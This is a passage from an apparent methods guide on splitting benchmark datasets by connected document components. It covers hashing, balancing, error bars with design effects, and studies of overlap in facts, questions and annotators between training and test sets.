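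The usual method for finding components is union-find. Every document starts with a pointer to itself. For each link, the program follows the pointers from each of the two linked documents to a root, which is a document that points to itself, and then makes one root point to the other. After the last link, two documents are in the same component exactly when their pointers lead to the same root. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) applies union-find to images made from malicious programs and keeps one image per group when building splits without duplicates.

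In pseudocode, with a simple rule for step 3:

```
for each document d:
    parent[d] = d

find(d):
    while parent[d] is not d:
        d = parent[d]
    return d

for each link (a, b):
    parent[find(a)] = find(b)

components = documents grouped by find(d)
shuffle the components with a recorded seed

for each component c:
    p = partition with the largest (target size - current size)
    assign every document in c to p

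cut each document into samples and give them its partition
```

Sizes are measured in samples, so the program needs an estimate of how many samples each document will yield. A word count is usually good enough.

The maker assigns documents to training or test before cutting them into samples. Long documents are often cut into chunks of a few hundred words, and neighbouring chunks often overlap so that no sentence loses its context. If a program cuts the documents first and then shuffles the chunks, it will put some sentences in both training and test. If the samples already exist, as in a published benchmark, the maker can give each one its document's component number and assign samples by that number alone.

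Here is an invented example with ten questions from seven documents.

| Document | Questions | Links |
|---|---|---|
| A. Harrow Bridge article, March revision | 1, 2 | B (same page) |
| B. Harrow Bridge article, June revision | 3 | A (same page), C (copy) |
| C. Harrow Bridge article on a mirror site | 4 | B (copy) |
| D. Ines Calder article | 5, 6 | none |
| E. Agency report in a morning paper | 7, 8 | F (copy) |
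| F. The same report in an evening paper | 9 | E (copy) |
| G. River Sele article | 10 | none |

The mirror site copied the June revision, which editors had changed so much since March that a search for copies matches C only with B. Processing the link between A and B makes A point to B. The link between B and C then makes B point to C, so A also leads to C. The link between E and F makes E point to F. The four roots are C, D, F and G, and their components have four, two, three and one questions, respectively.

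### A seeded shuffle or a hash

A seeded shuffle uses a random number generator that starts from a recorded number, so anyone with the same list of components gets the same order. But the order depends on the whole list, so adding one article to the benchmark can produce a completely different split from the same seed. With an 80/20 split, about 80% of the new test set would then come from the old training set, and it would not be a fair test of a model trained on the earlier release.

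A program can assign each group by hashing its key. For example, it can convert the key to a number, divide by 100, and put the group in training if the remainder is from 0 to 79 and in test otherwise. The result depends only on the key, so adding articles does not move the existing ones. Two teams that build different datasets from the same pages will also assign each page to the same split, provided they use the same function and cut-off. Schuster and colleagues had to copy FEVER's assignments to get that agreement for VitaminC. The function must be a fixed one such as SHA-256, because some built-in functions, including Python's for text, give different results in each run.

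TREC CAR, a shared evaluation of systems that gather Wikipedia passages on a topic, used this method. According to its *Data Selection Criteria*, the organisers took a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2016, hashed each page's name with SipHash, and used the result modulo 2 to put half the pages in training and half in test. They split the pages before discarding lists, disambiguation pages and articles with few sections, so changing those filters would not have moved any page to the other side. The split separates the articles and their outlines, but systems search a single collection that contains the paragraphs of both halves in random order.

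TREC CAR's key was the page name, which can change. If editors rename "Green Sea Turtle", the new name has an even chance of landing in the other half. Under an 80/20 split, the chance of a renamed page moving between training and test is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. For a wiki, the page ID is a safer key.

The organisers also used the hash of the page name to divide the training half into five folds. Reusing a hash can leave some folds empty. If the training half has only even hashes and the folds come from the remainder after division by four, two of the four folds will get no pages. Division by five does not have this problem. Adding a fixed word to the page name before hashing it again avoids the problem for any number of folds.

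Assigning groups by hash gives only approximate split sizes. With 1,000 equal groups and a 20% test share, the test set will usually have between 175 and 225 groups. With 50 groups it may have between 4 and 16, so shuffling the groups works better for a small benchmark.

Hashing each document separately would split copies between training and test, so the program must hash one key for the whole component, such as its lowest page ID. However, a new document can lower that ID or join two components, which can change the assignment of existing documents. The safest practice with either method is to publish the assignment itself. Kocur published the full list of document identifiers on each side, and Avram and Ţurcaş released a file that records the group of every text. New documents that link to an existing component can join its partition, but a document that links a training component to a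 test component is best left out.

### Why not hold out the end of a sorted list

Code for training language models often reads the files in alphabetical order, joins them into one long text and holds out the last 1%. Kocur's training program does this unless the user supplies a split. In his corpus of old Polish texts, the names of files from the Internet Archive begin with "ia_" and those from the online library Wolne Lektury begin with "wl_", so the Wolne Lektury files come last. Kocur calculated that the last 1% would have been 2,827 documents, including all 2,714 from Wolne Lektury. Those 2,714 would have made up 74% of the held-out text, leaving nothing from that library in the training partition.

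Such a split would pass a check for shared documents, because no document is on both sides, but its test set is not a fair sample of the corpus. Kocur tested three models of different sizes. Their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a word, was 0.143 to 0.158 nats per token higher on Wolne Lektury than on the Internet Archive. Moving to the next larger model lowered the loss by about 0.2, so the choice of held-out files would have hidden roughly seven tenths of that gain.

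Part of the difference comes from measuring loss per token. Wolne Lektury's modern spelling breaks into longer tokens, and when Kocur measured loss per byte, the models did better on that library. However, his models had trained on most of its texts. A model trained under the sorted split would have seen none of them and would probably have done worse.

The same mistake is easy to make whenever identifiers reflect something about the documents. New wiki pages get higher page IDs, so the end of a list sorted by page ID contains the newest articles. Sorting web addresses groups pages by site.

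### Balancing sizes and labels

Components differ in size, so putting 60% of them in training does not necessarily put 60% of the samples there. The pseudocode therefore assigns each component to the partition furthest below its target number of samples. Suppose the targets for the ten questions are six for training and two each for validation and test, with ties going first to training and then to validation. If the program takes the components from largest to smallest, the Harrow Bridge's four questions and the agency report's three go to training, Calder's two to validation and the Sele's one to test, giving sizes of 7, 2 and 1. If it takes the agency report first, then Calder, the bridge and the Sele, the sizes are 5, 4 and 1. No order gives exactly 6, 2 and 2, because only Calder has two questions and the other components cannot be combined to make two.

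Assigning the largest components first gives the closest fit to the target sizes. However, training starts furthest below its target, so it receives the largest components, and the test set gets mostly small ones. If large components come from popular articles, the test set will mostly cover obscure articles. A random order avoids this, and the fit is still good when there are many components. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, shuffled 664 components containing 1,833 samples and applied the largest-deficit rule with targets of 60%, 20% and 20%. This produced partitions of 1,097, 362 and 374 samples, all within eight of their targets. With fewer components, a benchmark maker can try many seeds and keep the one that gives sizes closest to the targets, as long as the choice does not depend on any model's score.

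The mix of labels also needs care, because a difference in the share of fake articles between training and test caused most of the drop in F1 that Verma measured. Stratifying means keeping label proportions similar in every partition. When components must stay whole, the program counts the samples for each label and assigns each component to the partition where it brings the counts closest to their targets.

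Most researchers use functions from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its three main grouped splitters all keep every group whole, but they differ in their other features.

- scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* divides the data into folds for cross-validation and puts each group in the test set exactly once. The folds are only roughly equal. In the documentation's own example, three groups of two samples go into two folds, which gives test sets of four samples and two. One page of the documentation describes the aim as similar numbers of samples per fold and another as similar numbers of groups, so it is worth counting both. The option to shuffle the groups exists only since version 1.6.
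- scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit* draws random splits, and its test_size setting is a share of the groups, not of the samples. Suppose 100 pages have five questions each and one page has 500. A test size of 20% then gives a test set of about 100 questions four times in five and about 600 otherwise. If the function draws several splits, their test sets can overlap.
- scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* tries to keep the label proportions equal across folds. When a few groups hold many of the samples, this becomes impossible, and the result is close to that of GroupKFold.

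These functions use the group labels that the user passes and do not detect links, so the labels should be component numbers, not page IDs.

Errors can also occur before the splitter runs. Grynets and colleagues specified grouping in a configuration file, but their script did not apply the setting and treated each sample as its own component. They found the error only in a later audit, then wrote a test that checks every pair of partitions for shared group keys and identical text. The test failed on the old split and passed on the new one. Such a test takes a few lines of code and is worth running on the finished files, because checking only the grouping code would miss a mistake in a later step.

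### When components grow too large

Each kind of link makes components larger, and two kinds together can join nearly all the samples into one component. Grynets and colleagues tested an AI agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. Each sample pairs a snippet from Oracle's documentation with the most similar example in PostgreSQL's, called the target, and the score measures how closely the agent's output agrees with the target. Several snippets can have the same target, so their samples should stay together. Samples from the same family of documentation pages are also related.

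Grouping by target alone gave the 664 components, the largest with 51 samples, or 2.8% of the total. Grouping by target and family together put 1,754 of the 1,833 samples, or 96%, in one component. That left 79 samples, far fewer than the 367 needed for a 20% test set. A family contains snippets with many different targets, and a target has snippets from several families, so shared targets and shared families together link almost every sample.

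Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this effect in six collections of instructions and similar texts. They linked passages with nearly the same wording, then passages from the same document, then both. Besides the share of passages in the largest component, they computed an effective number of components,

C_eff = 1 / Σⱼ pⱼ²,

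where pⱼ is the share of passages in component j. It equals the actual number when all components are the same size, and falls towards 1 as one of them takes over.

| Collection | Largest component, similar wording | Largest component, same document | Largest component, both | Effective components, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 1.02 |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% | 5.8 |
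| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 52 |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% | 75 |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 49 |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 267 |

In Doc2Dial, neither kind of link looks like a problem by itself. With both, a split could put the giant component in training, but that would leave only about 380 of the 31,602 passages, spread over 17 components, for the test set. WIQA has few similar passages in different documents, so few links join its documents. Two of the six collections collapsed, but this doesn't show how common the problem is, because Zheng and Xu already knew about MyFixit when they chose the collections. They also could not tell whether links between documents or the total number of links caused the collapse, because the two measures ranked the collections almost identically.

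A benchmark maker facing a giant component has several options, and each has a cost:

- Drop one kind of link. Grynets and colleagues kept the target links, because a shared target gives away the reference answer, and gave up the family links. In their final split, 88 of the 113 test families also occur in training.
- Ignore stock passages when searching for copies. If hundreds of repair guides tell the reader to disconnect the battery, a link based on that sentence joins guides that have nothing else in common.
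- Remove the documents that connect otherwise separate clusters. Zheng and Xu describe methods from molecular biology that do this, including Lo-Hi, which removes molecules until the rest can be split. The benchmark becomes smaller.
- Cap the size of groups. Lobandi and colleagues let a ready-made altered copy of a photograph join the group of its original only if the group would stay within 500 images. A cap can leave a copy free to land in another partition, so it is safer to discard the excess than to regroup it.

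### What grouping did to three benchmarks

Grynets and colleagues first tested their agent on the faulty split, where 72% of the 367 test samples had a target that also occurred in training. A program with no language model, which copied the target of the most similar training snippet, scored 0.222 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best version of the agent scored 0.163. After they grouped the samples by target, the copying program's score fell to 0.119, and its exact matches with the reference fell from 47 to none. When they reran the agent on the new split, it scored higher than the copying program. But the agent's memory of past translations, which had seemed to help on the old split, made no measurable difference once they weighted each target equally.

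*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a split by sample can differ from a split by document when each sample draws on two documents. The benchmark consists of pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts, and a model has to decide whether the two claims conflict and whether a difference in context, such as the country or the type of patient, explains the conflict. Each pair links two articles, and one abstract can supply claims for many pairs, so the researchers joined the articles into connected components and kept each component in one partition. They also kept an older version, in which they had only removed duplicate pairs.

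| | Older version, split by pair | Split by linked articles |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs with at least one abstract in training | 93.6% | 0% |
| Test pairs with both abstracts in training | 52.0% | 0% |
| Distinct test pairs that also occur in training | 13.0% | 0% |
| Trained model, F1 on conflicts explained by context | 0.521 | 0.401 |
| Trained model, accuracy | 0.588 | 0.693 |

Hossain and colleagues attribute the 12-point fall in F1 to the overlap of articles. That is probably the main cause, but the two versions also have different training and test sets, so the comparison cannot isolate it. Accuracy rose although F1 fell, which shows that much else changed. The new test set lacks three rare types of conflict, which makes the remaining choice easier. The older version also contained 635 repeated pairs, 591 of them with conflicting labels, so the model may have learned wrong answers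 from some of the leakage. The trained model's small lead over Mistral-7B, a general language model not trained on the benchmark, is a better sign that the trained model had relied on familiar articles. On the new test set, Mistral-7B scored 0.389, only about a point below the trained model.

The new split was meant to put 70% of the pairs in training and 15% each in validation and test, but the actual shares are 86%, 7% and 7%. Some of the gap is probably due to large components and to a rule that allowed only pairs labelled by a language model, not those labelled by simple heuristics, into the validation and test sets.

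Weck and Serra (2023), in *Data Leakage in Cross-Modal Retrieval Training*, separated the effect of copies from that of a smaller training set more carefully. They used SoundDesc, a set of 32,979 recordings from the BBC's sound effects archive, to test how well a system finds the recording that matches a written description. Audio fingerprinting software found 3,601 pairs of recordings that were copies or overlapped. Weck and Serra first removed from training the 1,388 files that had a copy in the validation or test set, leaving the test set unchanged. The share of descriptions for which the system ranked the right recording first fell from 31.3% to 26.6%. Removing the same number of files at random lowered it only to about 30%, so copies account for about 3 of the 4.7 points. For the 648 test recordings with a copy, removing the copies from training lowered the share from 52.2% to 21.6%.

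They made a new split instead of deleting files. They gave each pair of copies a group label, merged groups that shared a recording, and stratified by category, putting 15% of the files in validation and 15% in test. On this split, the same system ranked the right recording first for 27.3% of descriptions. They then merged these groups with a second set based on date, recordist and topic, because clips from one session can share background noise. This put 12,444 recordings into session groups, and the score fell to 20.4%. Combining the two kinds of link did not produce a giant component here, probably because copies mostly come from the same session. The 7-point fall suggests that the system had been using session noise, although clips from one session may also be harder to tell apart when they are all in the test set.

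### Error bars for a grouped test set

The effective sample size from the earlier discussion of siblings is N_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), for n samples with m per document. The denominator is known as the design effect. It is the variance of the score under grouped sampling divided by its variance if the samples were independent. The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between documents:

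ρ = Var_between / (Var_between + Var_within).

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as 1 when a model gets every question right on some articles and every question wrong on others, and as 0 when articles do not differ in difficulty. It adds that the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, 20 from each of 50 pages, and the correlation ρ between results on questions from the same page is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the questions carry as much information about accuracy as 149 independent ones. If the model answers 70% correctly, the 95% margin of error is ±7.4 points. Treating the questions as independent would give ±2.8 points.

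With 50 pages, five questions per page would give an effective size of 114, and adding more questions per page could never raise it above 50 / 0.3, or 167. A thousand questions spread over 200 pages have an effective size of 455. A benchmark maker with a fixed budget should therefore add pages before adding questions to existing pages.

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.3. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules and estimated the effective size at about 130. At an accuracy of 74%, using the effective size widens the margin of error from about 1 percentage point to 7.5. The three best language models were within one point of each other, and a test that accounted for the rules could not distinguish them. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a case closer to the example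 above, with ρ = 0.258 and an effective size of 407 for 2,400 language model answers, 20 per prompt.

When documents differ in size, the formula needs the document size averaged over samples, Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ, where mⱼ is the number of samples in document j. For a corpus of 946 news documents with 3 to 197 sentences each, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports a plain average of 14.8 sentences and a size-weighted average of 26.4. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 5.2 with the plain average and 8.6 with the weighted one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that N_eff is an approximation for the variance, so it is best used for planning a test set, and two other methods are better for the final error bar.

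The clustered standard error uses the answers directly. Write yᵢ for the score on sample i, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not, p̂ for the overall score and G for the number of documents. The formula adds up the deviations within each document before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( G/(G − 1) × Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (yᵢ − p̂) )² ).

Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four articles and gets 5, 5, 1 and 1 right. Its score is 12 out of 20, or 0.6, so the expected number of correct answers per article is 3. The deviations are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and the sum of their squares is 16. The standard error is √(16 × 4/3) / 20, or 0.23. The usual formula for independent questions gives 0.11.

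The other method is a bootstrap over documents. The program draws G documents at random with replacement, keeps all the samples from each document drawn, and computes the score. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores. Grynets and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions, and the Python library in *evalci* (2026) does the same kind of resampling for questions that share a passage.

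Both methods should use the connected component as the unit, because clustering by page ID would count an article and its mirror copy as independent if both were in the test set. Both methods also need enough groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), the usual minimum for clustered standard errors is about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. The example with four articles only illustrates the arithmetic.

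The difference between two models' scores on the same test set can be estimated more precisely than either score alone. Both models process the same difficult pages, so most of the variation between pages cancels out when the program computes the error bar from the score difference on each document. Widening the error bar for a comparison by the full design effect would overstate the uncertainty.

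A few large groups can still dominate an average over samples. In the rerun by Grynets and colleagues, the agent's memory raised the average score by 0.029 when each test sample counted equally. One target, shared by 42 of the 374 samples, accounted for 88% of that gain. When each of the 118 targets counted equally, the gain was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.017. Avram and Ţurcaş avoid the problem by averaging the model's outputs over all the files of one literary work before choosing an author, so each work counts once.

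## Facts, answers and annotators shared by different documents

In the invented example of seven documents, the articles on the Harrow Bridge and on Ines Calder had no link, so one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set. Both presumably state that Calder designed the bridge. A model that learns this from a training question about Calder can answer a test question about who designed the bridge without reading the bridge article. Neither article copies the other, so a search for shared wording would not detect the overlap.

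Different documents can also mention the same people, prompt the same question or carry labels from the same annotator. A document-level split does not prevent these overlaps between training and test data, and whether it should is partly disputed.

### Repeated questions and answers

Open-domain question answering tests whether a system can answer a factual question without being given a text to read. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined the three datasets that most researchers then used for this task. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, TriviaQA of questions from trivia websites, and WebQuestions of questions mined from a search engine. All three had random splits of question-answer pairs, and no question was repeated word for word.

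A program counted answer overlap by checking whether any accepted answer to a test question was also an accepted answer in training, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. Question overlap needed human judgement because two people rarely phrase a question identically. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked those with the same meaning and answer as the test question. Two annotators agreed on 93 of the 100 questions that both judged.

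| Share of test questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer also in training | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Same question in training, reworded | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA has the highest answer overlap partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. In a sample of 100 pairs of repeated questions, 81 differed by only a word or two.

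Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each kind of test question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. FiD and DPR look up Wikipedia passages before answering, while T5-11B and BART are language models that answer without looking anything up. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

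| System | All questions | Question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The nearest-neighbour program can only return answers found in the training set, yet it matched BART overall and beat it on TriviaQA, 28.9 to 26.7. T5-11B was the best of the five on repeated questions but much worse than FiD on the rest.

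These systems are long out of date, but the overlap is in the datasets and affects any newer model trained on them. The gaps between columns don't measure memorisation alone. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the non-overlapping questions, so those questions are probably harder for any system.

Grouping by document would have removed some of this overlap. Natural Questions takes its answers from Wikipedia articles, and two wordings of one question usually lead to the same article, so a split by article would keep most such pairs together. Unrelated questions that share an answer such as "India" or "2011" could still end up on opposite sides of the split. Splitting TriviaQA by web page would help less, because the same question can appear on two trivia sites.

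### New combinations and new names

In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at the questions that do not repeat. They broke each question into parts, such as the verb and the names, and sorted the test questions into three groups. Overlapping questions paraphrase a training question. Recombined questions use only parts that occur in training, but never all in one question. The remaining questions contain at least one name that is absent from the training questions.

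On Natural Questions, FiD, which retrieves passages, correctly answered 79% of the overlapping questions, 40% of the recombined ones and 48% of those with new names. T5-11B, which relies on memory alone, scored 81%, 17% and 13%. Questions with new names were therefore harder than recombined ones for T5-11B but easier for FiD.

Liu and colleagues tested this by taking 100 questions with a new name and replacing that name, in both the question and the retrieved passages, with one from training. FiD's answer stayed the same in 73 cases, so unfamiliar names were probably not its main obstacle. Familiar names did not reliably help it either, since accuracy on the recombined questions was lower when the name was frequent in training. Many of those questions concern countries, for which the system retrieves several similar figures and easily picks the wrong one.

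A more recent result also suggests that shared facts can matter little. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in which each question requires a chain of two to five facts. The researchers let single facts occur in both training and test to cover medicine broadly, but nearly all the test chains are new. Accuracy did not tend to rise with the number of consecutive facts that a test question shared with a training question. It was 82.0% with none and 78.4% with three.

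Only 1% of test questions share three facts, so the last figure is imprecise. Longer chains have more chances to share a fact but are probably harder, which could hide a benefit from sharing. A large advantage from single shared facts would probably still have been visible. The advantage seems to depend on whether the training set contains the whole answer or only one step towards it.

### WebSplit: the same facts in different sentences

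WebSplit is a benchmark for rewriting a long sentence as several short ones with the same meaning. Narayan, Gardent and colleagues (2017), in *Split and Rephrase*, built it from a corpus that pairs texts with the facts they express. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Birmingham, leader, John Clancy". They put 80% of the about 5,500 distinct long sentences in training and 10% each in validation and test, so no long sentence was in two partitions.

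Many long sentences can contain the same fact, and the short sentence that expresses that fact is often identical each time. Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, found that 89.8% of the distinct short sentences in the test set also occurred in the training set. The figure was 99% when repetitions were counted.

Aharoni and Goldberg trained an ordinary neural network on this split, and it reached a BLEU score of 77.5, compared with 48.9 for the best earlier system that also used only the text. The network had learned to recognise names and output memorised facts about them. Of the 1,693 short sentences it produced, 1,645 occurred word for word in the training set. When they entered only the name Alan Shepard, repeated three times, the network output that he was dead and had been a test pilot.

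They then made a new split in which each fact occurs in only one partition, while every relation type still occurs in training. Only one short sentence in the test set also occurred in training.

| System | BLEU, original split | BLEU, split by fact |
|---|---|---|
| Long sentence returned unchanged | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary neural network | 75.9 | 6.7 |
| Network that can copy words from its input | 87.5 | 25.0 |

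On the new split, both networks scored far below a program that leaves its input unchanged. In a manual check of 20 long sentences from each validation set, the ordinary network's correct short sentences fell from 36 out of 49 on the old split to none on the new one.

Part of this drop occurs because only 62% of the test vocabulary appears in training under the new split, compared with 96% before, and the ordinary network cannot easily produce a word that was not in its training data. The network that copies words avoids most of that problem, so its drop of 62 points is the fairer measure of the effect of shared facts. The copying network scored 25.5 on the updated release of WebSplit, which also keeps each fact in one partition.

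Splitting data by fact does not prevent the same sentence patterns from appearing in both training and test sets, a problem similar to that of shared templates. *Small but Mighty* (2020) reports that 100 randomly chosen test sentences from WebSplit fell into three grammatical patterns, each with its own cue words. A program with hand-written rules for those patterns matched the best neural model.

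### Repeated names

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, such as "Haiti" and "his country". *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution* (Moosavi and Strube, 2017) reports how many of the coreferent expressions in the test set of CoNLL, the standard benchmark, were also coreferent expressions in the training set, leaving out pronouns. The share was 37% for telephone conversations, 76% for Bible texts, and between 38% and 49% for the other five genres.

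They then removed one genre at a time from training and tested on that genre. The table gives F1 under LEA, a coreference metric, for the genre with the most overlap and for one with little.

| System | Bible, with Bible texts in training | Bible, without | Weblogs, with weblogs in training | Weblogs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deep-coref, a neural network | 71.0 | 57.6 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| cort, using words and grammatical features | 66.0 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
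| Hand-written rules | 56.9 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 |

When Bible texts were left out of the training data, deep-coref's lead over the rule-based system fell from 14 points to less than one. On WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles annotated under the same guidelines, deep-coref led by only 2 points, compared with 12 on the full CoNLL test set.

Removing a genre takes away its style as well as its names, so repeated names do not account for the whole drop. A version of cort without word features still lost 6.5 points on the Bible texts, compared with 10.6 for the full version. Moosavi and Strube therefore recommend testing on other genres or datasets as well as the usual test set, but they do not argue for giving up word features.

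### The same annotator on both sides

Benchmark makers often pay a small group of workers to write questions, and each worker has habits. One worker may make wrong options shorter than right ones. If that worker's questions are in both the training and test sets, a model can exploit the habit even if the questions come from different documents.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant tested this on three datasets with known writers in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs, written by 380 people, for judging whether one sentence follows from another. OpenBookQA has about 5,500 science questions written by 84 people, and CommonsenseQA has about 11,000 questions written by 132.

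When each sample included its writer's identifier, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, a model had to identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the top five MNLI writers.

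Finally, they held out all the questions from five occasional writers and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They repeated this for five such groups.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy with unseen writers, five groups |
|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −12.4 to −23.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Some writers also write harder questions than others, which can change a score for reasons unrelated to their habits. To separate difficulty from habits, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's questions into the training set while keeping the set the same size. If the questions were simply hard, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but hardly changed on MNLI, which has more writers and far more samples. Some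 of the rise could come from subject matter, since one writer's questions may draw on related facts.

Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test sets. The evidence for this is strong for small datasets in which a few people wrote most of the questions, but weak for large ones. Sharing writers between the sets can also have little effect when people write for themselves. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) found that allowing the same authors in training and test raised F1 by only about 0.7 points, to 90%.

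When annotators supply labels instead of text, each sample comes from both a text and a person. Some researchers train models to predict how a particular person will judge a text, and for these models, splitting by text tests something different from splitting by person.

| Split | What training and test share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| By single judgement | Texts and annotators | New judgements by known people on known texts |
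| By text | Annotators | Judgements by known people on new texts |
| By annotator | Texts | Judgements by new people on known texts |

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) uses the second and third of these. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses all three on a collection of verdicts about everyday conflicts, and reports that the split by text had been the hardest in earlier work. The comments in that collection connect all the posts and annotators, so grouping by both would produce one giant component. Holding out both new people and new texts would require discarding every verdict that links a training text to a test person or a test text to a training person.

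Every annotator in the test sets of a shared task on annotator disagreement was also in the training data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) lists this as a limitation, because systems will often have to deal with people they have no data on.

### VitaminC's COVID-19 claims

VitaminC, a fact-checking benchmark made from Wikipedia edits, keeps each article in one partition, and Aarnes and Setty note that no claim text appears in more than one partition. Its topics are still concentrated. Schuster and colleagues report that about 15% of the claims based on real edits concern COVID-19. In a sample of 100 real-edit claims, 48 were about quantities, such as case counts.

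Articles about the pandemic in a country, its region and the world may all give the same case count on the same day. If the country's article is in the training set and the region's article is in the test set, the same figure can appear in both sets. If VitaminC's test set has the same share of COVID-19 claims as the whole benchmark, about 5,200 of its 34,481 real-edit pairs could be affected. This is an inference from the topics, because nobody appears to have measured how many facts different VitaminC articles share.

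The effect on scores is probably small, because a remembered case count helps on one version of the evidence sentence and hurts on the other. Many test claims appear with both the old and the new version, and Aarnes and Setty count 5,227 such pairs among the test claims about numbers. A benchmark of COVID-19 questions without evidence would not have this protection.

### Leakage or ordinary knowledge

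Some researchers would not call shared facts leakage. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) write in *FictionalQA* that memorising facts in a form that generalises is "almost always considered a desirable trait" in language models. A user who asks why cats see well in the dark wants a correct answer, and does not care whether the model learned it from an article about cat eyes. On this view, a split that removes every shared fact tests an ability that users do not need.

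The opposing argument is that a benchmark score should reflect the ability the benchmark is named for. Neural networks trained on the original WebSplit mostly reproduced memorized facts about familiar names, yet their scores suggested that they could split sentences. A user who entered a sentence about an unfamiliar person would have received nonsense.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested how much shared facts help in a controlled comparison. They generated documents about invented events, so that no model could know the facts beforehand, and fine-tuned language models on two splits. One split held out some documents about every event, and the other held out a third of the events entirely. All the models predicted the held-out text better with the first split, where the training documents described the same events, but the difference was small.

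The result was similar on multiple-choice questions. After training on documents about some of the events, Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much on questions about events missing from those documents as on questions about the events they covered. Much of its gain therefore came from something other than the particular facts, such as the style of the invented texts or details that recur across events. The models were fine-tuned for only a few hundred steps, with 5% of each batch on the invented events, so a model that trains repeatedly on a small benchmark may depend on shared facts much more.

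The disagreement mostly concerns different tasks. If the input contains everything needed for the answer, as in WebSplit, a model has no legitimate use for remembered facts, so overlap in facts between training and test data is leakage. Coreference resolution is less clear-cut. Moosavi and Strube accept that a model can gain real knowledge from its training pairs, such as that Haiti is a country, but they doubt that knowledge drawn mainly from one training set is much use elsewhere.

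Question answering without a supplied text tests knowledge, so it is acceptable for training and test questions to rely on the same fact. Even a repeated question may be acceptable, because people do type the same questions into search engines. If future users repeat the training questions as often as the test set does, the overall score is a fair estimate of the accuracy they will see, which is the exception that Kapoor and Narayanan allow. The score is a poor guide for users who repeat training questions less often. Overlap in annotators is harder to defend, because a system's users will almost never be the workers who wrote its benchmark.

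### Reporting two scores

Researchers don't need to settle this dispute if they publish separate scores for overlapping and non-overlapping test samples. Readers who regard shared facts as knowledge can use the overall score, and those who regard them as leakage can use the score on non-overlapping samples.

A reader can also combine the separate scores to match an intended use. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of questions that repeat a training question, repeat only an answer or repeat neither, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores on each kind, the expected score is

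S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃.

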